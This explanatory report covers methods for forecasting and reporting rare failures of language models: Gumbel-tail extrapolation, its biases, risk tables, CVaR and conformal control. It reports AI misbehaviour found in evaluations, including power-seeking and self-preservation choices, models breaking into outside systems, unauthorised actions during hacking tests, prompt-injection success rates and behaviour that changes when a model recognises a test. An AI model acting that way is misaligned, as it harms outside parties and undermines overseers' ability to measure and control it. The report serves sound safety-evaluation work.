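μ sets the distribution's location and β its spread. For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε, so the logarithm of the chance is nearly −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues show that if the highest of many scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores is also approximately straight on this log scale. They call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

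The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with training, where a model's error tends to fall predictably as developers add computing power. Searching more inputs for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so its results might improve just as predictably. They offer this only as intuition. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ten scores from a sample of 1,000 are far enough into the tail for the line to hold. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on how well it predicts.

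### Tests with dangerous requests

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, such as culturing pathogens. For each, a Claude model trained without refusals wrote 100,000 differently worded requests. The researchers then calculated how likely each of four models was to reply with a specific sentence containing the answer. This takes far less computing than sampling thousands of replies. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

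The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the scores instead of only the highest ten. The table gives the average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale to factors. The first and last rows are for the full sentence, and the middle row is for a single key word in it.

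| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of inputs above a high threshold | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | about 20 | about 330 |

The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, and 72% were within a factor of ten, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But many of the true probabilities were extremely small, some far below one in a billion, and an error of three orders of magnitude matters little at that level.

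The Gumbel-tail method also underestimated the highest probability less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Its accuracy improved more with extra data as well. Raising the number of test requests from 100 to 1,000 cut its average error from a factor of about 105 to 22, while the log-normal fit's error fell only from about 260 to 210.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor stand-in for the probability of a harmful reply, because a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted any reply that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest.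 When no test request succeeded more than half the time but some deployment request did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The test required at least a million replies, but sampling from an altered copy of the model, as Angell and colleagues do, could reduce the number needed.

### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

The method can also forecast misbehaviour that users aren't trying to cause. Companies that build products on a language model give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about its job and tone. Some harmless-looking system prompts might make a model more likely to seek power than others do. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law, and tested them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

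Under each system prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions about power-seeking (41 questions), self-preservation (33) and copying itself or important information elsewhere (33). In one power-seeking question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or choose the misaligned option, which is to create new policies that fundamentally shape how the agency governs. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option, and the researchers forecast its highest value over tens of thousands of system prompts.

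The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Anthropic's summary highlights this comparison, but the averages include questions on which a test prompt had already made the model choose the misaligned option. A developer most needs a forecast when no test prompt has done so yet. In those cases the average error was 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the log-normal fit, a much smaller advantage. The forecasts still gave false reassurance much less often. With 100 or 200 test prompts, they underestimated the highest probability about 22% of the time, compared with about 92% for the log-normal fit.

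When the researchers combined each system prompt's results on ten randomly chosen questions, the two methods had similar errors. They warned that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended use.

### Why the forecasts are usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the Gumbel-tail method overestimates on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. The error comes from the second step, which estimates the rarity of each of the ten highest scores from its rank alone. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 score, but the true rarity varies from sample to sample, and its average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,780. The error is much smaller for the tenth highest score, which the method treats as about 1 in 100 when the average is about 1 in 105. The ten scores therefore span a wider range of rarity than the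 method assumes, so it overestimates how quickly scores rise with rarity, and its forecast rises too quickly.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the average size of this error for forecasts from the ten highest scores. The table applies their results to the example above, assuming 1,000 test inputs and an exactly straight tail. The averages are taken over scores and then converted back to probabilities.

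| Deployment inputs | Average highest probability | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 1 million | 8.5% | 19% |

The actual values are a little above those on the line (1.7% for 100,000 inputs, for instance) because the highest of n scores is, on average, somewhat rarer than 1 in n. The forecasts are more than twice the actual values. Jones and colleagues noticed the same tendency to overestimate in their own results, and it grew with the length of the forecast.

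An earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes overestimating as the safer error. The later version warns against relying on the overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores in the fit, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail. A different rule for assigning rarity to ranks can remove the average error for a straight tail, and an evaluator could then add a margin of known size. But no such rule removes the random variation, since ten scores from a different test set would give a different line.

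### Curved tails

If the tail isn't straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. In the example, −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in inputs. If it shrank by half in each of the next two steps instead, the riskiest of 100,000 inputs would fail about 10% of the time, far more than the forecast of 1.7%. If it shrank by only a fifth, the true figure would be about 0.3%. Even normally distributed scores have a curved tail, in which high scores become rare faster than they would on a straight line, so the method overestimates the highest scores.

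Scores of real conversations have tails of very different shapes, depending on what is measured. Schwarzer and Niekum scored WildChat conversations on five measures, including reply length and toxicity, and used 5,000 of them at a time to forecast the highest score among 50,000. They express the errors in units of the tail's slope, the rise in score when inputs become about 2.7 times rarer. A straight tail would give an average overestimate of 0.79 units. The actual averages ranged from an overestimate of 2.46 units, for toxicity, to an underestimate of 0.66. The researchers think several of the overestimates came from scores that level off near a maximum while the straight-line forecast keeps rising.

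They also tested eleven open-weight models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The score depended on how likely the model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, the researchers used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose this example for its large error, but the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the method's usual overestimate to offset the effects of a real tail.

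### When the test set misses a kind of input

The most dangerous error comes from a separate kind of input that the test set happens not to contain. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time, and that the other requests follow the line in the example. If ε is the trick's share of requests, the chance that M test inputs don't include it but N deployment inputs do is

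(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

With 1,000 test inputs and 100,000 deployment inputs, there is a 90% chance that no test input uses the trick. In that case, the evaluator would fit the line entirely to ordinary requests and forecast a worst case of around 1.7%, or somewhat more with the usual overestimate. But about ten deployment requests would use the trick, and each would fail half the time, causing about five failures in total. The line implies an average of 0.13.

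The ten highest test scores could lie on a straight line and still give no sign of this. In Anthropic's comparison, a hot spring at the bottom of the lake can't be detected from readings taken at the top. Fitting a more complex curve wouldn't help either, because the scores of ordinary requests may carry no information about the trick.

The larger the deployment, the more kinds of input it can include that a test missed. A test of 1,000 inputs will probably miss any given kind rarer than about 1 in 1,400. A deployment of 100,000 inputs will almost certainly include any given kind more common than about 1 in 33,000, and a deployment of 100 million will almost certainly include any given kind more common than about 1 in 33 million.

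Kinds of input that the test set does contain can also distort the forecast if there are only a few examples. In a random test of 1,000 conversations, for example, the fitted line may depend heavily on whether the sample includes no crises, one or three. If crises are the riskiest inputs and the test contains far more than ten, the ten highest scores will usually all come from crises, and the line will describe the correct part of the tail.

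Some successful tests of forecasting couldn't have revealed this weakness. Angell and colleagues assigned 30% of their reworded harmful requests at random to a test set and the rest to a deployment set. They estimated the chance that at least one of n new inputs has an elicitation probability above τ as 1 − F^n, where F is the share of test inputs with a probability of at most τ. The forecasts were accurate, but the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Each request also had 25 rewordings, so every request in the deployment set almost certainly had at least one rewording in the test set. The forecasts were therefore tested only on new wordings of familiar requests.

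### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, make a forecast from the test set, and compare it with the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that lower an input's risk.

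In the first of the two main experiments, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training. A typical forecast was then off by a factor of about 2, down from nearly 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely.

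In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts had many traps, and the researchers used 96 layouts to forecast the worst of 1,920. Their method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from simply training the agent to perform better. Their method did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, when the factors were 52 for their method and 26 for the simpler training.

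Results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempts with the toxic WildChat prompts ruined the model's replies. A version that keeps the model close to its original behaviour reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

Unknown kinds of input remain a problem for this approach. The researchers knew which attacks and trap layouts were rare and dangerous, and included them in training. They tested the trained models on new passwords and layouts, but not on new kinds of attack or trap. A developer who has enough examples of a dangerous kind of input to train on can also test the model on that kind directly. The training is therefore most useful for a developer who needs many later forecasts from small test sets and expects the same kinds of danger to recur.

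Training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. In the password game, the score covers only the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none.

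### When to trust a forecast

The evidence is best for forecasts that extend a test by a factor of about 100, with test and deployment inputs from the same source. Jones and colleagues extended theirs by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test conversations to one day's traffic of 100 million would take five, and no one has checked a forecast that long. Jones and colleagues also didn't test what happens when people start using the model differently. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, using only the mildest kind of attack to forecast the others raised the typical error from a factor of nearly 60 to about 5,000.

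An evaluator can check for a curved tail by fitting the line to a small random part of the test set and comparing its forecast of the highest score in the rest with the actual one. It also helps to read the ten highest-scoring inputs. If nine are ordinary requests and one involves a crisis, the line has been fitted to two kinds of input and probably describes neither.

When an evaluator already knows about a dangerous kind of input, the best remedy is to forecast it separately. A forecast from 1,000 random conversations has to extrapolate 100,000-fold to cover a day's traffic of 100 million. If 0.1% of that traffic is crises, there are 100,000 crisis conversations a day, and a forecast from 1,000 of them has to extrapolate only 100-fold. That is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested, and every score in the fit comes from a crisis conversation. The evaluator still has to make sure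 that those 1,000 conversations resemble real crises, including rare types such as messages in a private code.

No such remedy exists for a kind of input that nobody has identified, and a low forecast provides no information about it if the test set contains no examples of it.

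## Reporting the risk and deciding on release

People who decide on a release need to see the results for every stratum side by side, including strata where the tests found no failures. They also need to see which traffic nobody tested.

### A risk table for Model A

The table below shows this for Model A from the invented example. It adds a stratum for requests for help with making a weapon, which the earlier tables counted as routine. Suppose that these requests are 0.01% of the sampled traffic and that a failure on one is a million times as bad as a failed routine conversation. Expected harm is traffic share times severity times either the observed failure rate or its 95% upper limit.

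| Stratum | Traffic share | Severity | Tests | Failures | Limit on failure rate | Expected harm | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 94.99% | 1 | 150 | 3 | 5.1% | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Personal advice | 4.9% | 20 | 150 | 3 | 5.1% | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Crisis | 0.1% | 5,000 | 700 | 70 | 12.1% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Weapons requests | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0 |
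| Total | 100% | | 1,300 | 76 | | 0.54 | 1.70 |
| Not sampled: chats with attached files | unknown | unknown | 0 | – | 100% | unknown | unknown |

Weapons requests add nothing to the estimate of 0.54, because the model passed all 300 tests. But by the rule of three, it could still fail up to about 1% of the time, which would add 1.0 units of harm per conversation, more than the upper limits for the other three strata combined. The four upper limits total 1.70, which is a cautious figure because the true failure rates are unlikely to all be at their limits at once.

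The limit of 1.0 also depends heavily on how many tests the evaluator ran. With no failures in 30 tests it would be nearly 10, and with none in 6,000 it would be 0.05. A high limit with no observed failures is a reason to run more tests before rejecting the model. In this case the evaluator can do that by writing the requests directly.

A company can easily leave out the last row, and may not know what belongs in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

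That search also shows why a report should state the denominator of each rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The larger set included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so the second rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it has the opportunity to hack.

Safeguards can have gaps in coverage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. A failure rate measured with the filters on wouldn't apply to them.

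### Expected harm or a ceiling

The simplest decision rule is to release a model if its expected harm is below some limit, or below that of the model it would replace. This rule counts every kind of failure, so a company can't approve a model because it improved on one stratum if it got worse on a more harmful one. The rule also allows trade-offs, which is reasonable when the harms are similar.

The main objection to the total is that it depends on severities that nobody can measure well. If a weapons failure were ten times as bad as the table assumes, the limit on total expected harm would rise from 1.70 to about 10.6. Severities can also change with the model. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model took reckless or destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, but that they tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable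 models. An evaluator who reused the old severities would count the lower rate but miss the worse consequences.

A company can instead set a ceiling on each serious type of failure. Suppose it allows at most one mishandled crisis in 50,000 conversations, which is 2% of crises. Model A fails in 10% of crises, far over the ceiling. Model B fails in 1%, but the evaluator needs enough tests to confirm that it is under the ceiling. Three failures in 300 tests put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 2.6%, which is too high. Seven failures in 700 tests lower that limit to 1.9%, which is enough for B to pass.

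Ceilings don't require anyone to decide how many bad recipes equal one mishandled crisis, and better recipes can't compensate for worse crisis replies. But they cover only the types of failure on the list. A model just under ten ceilings could also do more total harm than one slightly over a single ceiling.

A ceiling is of little use unless the company states it before seeing the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz calls the assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what biology score would have triggered the next threshold, but adds that most of these decisions have been good and agrees with the one on biology.

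### The worst share of outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average harm in the worst share q of outcomes:

CVaR = (1/q)·∫ H(u) du, with u running from 1 − q to 1

Here H(u) is the level of harm that a share u of conversations don't exceed. In 10,000 of Model A's conversations, leaving out weapons requests, the worst 1% is 100 conversations. On average these include one failed crisis, 9.8 failed advice conversations and 89.2 failed routine ones, so

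CVaR = (1 × 5,000 + 9.8 × 20 + 89.2 × 1)/100 ≈ 53

The result depends on the choice of q:

| Worst share, q | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 53 | 8.8 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 518 |
| 0.001% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

CVaR keeps many harmless conversations from diluting the worst ones, and it doesn't require a list of grave failures. It is also more informative than a percentile, because the harm at the 99th percentile is 1 for both models even though the models differ.

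But if q is too small, CVaR can't distinguish the models either. The worst 0.001% of outcomes are all failed crises for both A and B, although A has ten times as many failed crises overall. If A's crisis failures doubled, its CVaR at 0.01% would still be 5,000. There is no settled rule for choosing q. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to train one model that can switch between values of q during use, but leaves open which value suits a given application.

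CVaR still requires severity scores, and it depends on the outcomes with the least data. The worst 1% of 1,000 random conversations is ten conversations. For the worst 0.01%, an evaluator would need 100,000 conversations to get ten.

All three rules can also favour a model that refuses too much. Abhishek and colleagues, who rank models by their CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts, warn that a low score may reflect refusal or deflection instead of a safe and useful answer. A risk table should therefore include the rate of unnecessary refusals, or the severity scale should count them as failures.

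For a release decision, ceilings seem best for the few types of failure that no improvement elsewhere could justify. Expected harm seems best for comparing models that stay under those ceilings. CVaR is a useful extra check when a company can defend its choice of q.

### Conformal tail risk control

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe a way to keep CVaR below a chosen limit without retraining the model. It filters replies by an automated harm score and uses human ratings to decide how strict the filter should be:

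1. Have the model write several replies to each of a set of sample prompts. Score every reply automatically, and have people rate it too.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the replies with automated scores below it. Record the worst human rating among them for each prompt.
3. Calculate the CVaR of these ratings across the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the loosest cut-off for which this figure stays within the limit, both there and at every stricter cut-off.

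In use, the model keeps writing replies until one scores below the cut-off. The CVaR of the human ratings will then be within the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This holds even if the automated score is a poor match for human judgement, but the filter is then stricter and the model has to write more replies before one passes.

The main version of the guarantee is proved only for large samples, despite the paper's broader claim of guarantees for finite ones. Two more cautious versions do hold for finite samples. The guarantee also requires the prompts in use to come from the same distribution as the sample prompts. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which controls CVaR during training, has essentially the same restriction.

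The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B's replies to 10,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text from a model. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it provided the automated scores. CVaR stayed within the limit on prompts held back for testing.

These tests covered the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outcomes, but the shares that matter for crises are much smaller. The researchers used 6,000 prompts to set the cut-off, so the worst 10% was 600 prompts. The worst 0.01% would be less than one prompt, so the method's margin for error would mean very little.

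### When people search for failures

The rarity of a failure in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how hard it is to find on purpose. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 weapons requests a day and fails on one in a million wordings of such requests. Ordinary users would trigger a failure about once every 100 days.

Someone who uses a script to send a million different wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that makes the model fail. If they post it online and 1,000 people use it the next day, the model fails 1,000 times that day instead of an expected 0.01. Failures rise because the mix of inputs within the stratum has changed. The model is the same, and weapons requests have grown only from 0.01% to 0.011% of traffic.

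This affects every estimate based on past use, including replayed conversations, weighted samples and forecasts from a fitted tail. These estimates average over past inputs, so they can describe the risk from ordinary users who keep behaving as before, but they set no upper limit on the harm from people who search for inputs that cause harm. The guarantee from conformal tail risk control fails for the same reason.

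*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) offers guarantees for data that change over time or that an opponent chooses. Its method adjusts as losses come in. A chatbot company often never learns of the harm its chatbot causes, so to use this method it would have to rely on its graders to detect failures.

When the risk comes from attackers, a more useful figure is the chance that they succeed within a given number of attempts. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which hidden instructions in outside content tried to make an agent do something harmful. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% after 15 attempts would mean about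 0.6% per attempt and 45% after 100. Some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, so the actual rate would probably rise more slowly.

Failure rates can also change greatly when nobody is attacking the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet use.

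Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of an earlier AISI test with real internet access. Those actions affected real people and organisations. The 21% rate applies to one kind of hacking test with the usual safeguards off. Using it to predict behaviour in ordinary coding work, or using a low rate from ordinary coding work to predict behaviour in the test, would give a very inaccurate forecast.

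### How system cards report rare behaviour

Some system cards give enough detail to fill in part of a risk table. For example, OpenAI reports that its simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks produced 34 flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Neither model had any flags at severity 4, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan.

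By the rule of three, Astra could still take severity-4 actions in up to about 1 task in 18,000. If one such action does more than 11 times as much harm as a severity-3 action, the expected harm at that rate is greater than the harm from all 34 flagged actions. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI published the counts, but the counts are only as reliable as the automated monitor that flagged the actions.

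Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gives upper limits for the rates found by monitoring internal use. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model), and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. The second limit would still allow up to 200 cases in 100 million completions. The unit also matters, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task. If each task has 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 2% of tasks.

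Anthropic mostly describes the most serious risks in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and raises the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. In April, Anthropic had called the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Precise numbers for such risks would be hard to defend, but without even a rough range, readers can't tell whether the assessed risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

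Reported rates can also be wrong if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that this recognition seemed to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI partly checked for this effect when comparing Astra with Sol. After it removed the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra had 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer before.

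Few published rates are forecasts that anyone could check later. Anthropic's percentages describe past internal use. Anthropic did publish a check on its 24-hour safety assessment of Mythos Preview, which it ran before staff could use the model as an agent. The assessment ended with a recommendation to go ahead, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic attributes this partly to the small number of transcripts, since many of the worst behaviours are rare.

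With *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI can check its forecasts for ChatGPT against real traffic after a release. A risk table could add two columns showing the forecast and actual rates for the previous model. Anyone deciding on the next release would then see the large error on calculator hacking, for example, and know not to rely on that row.
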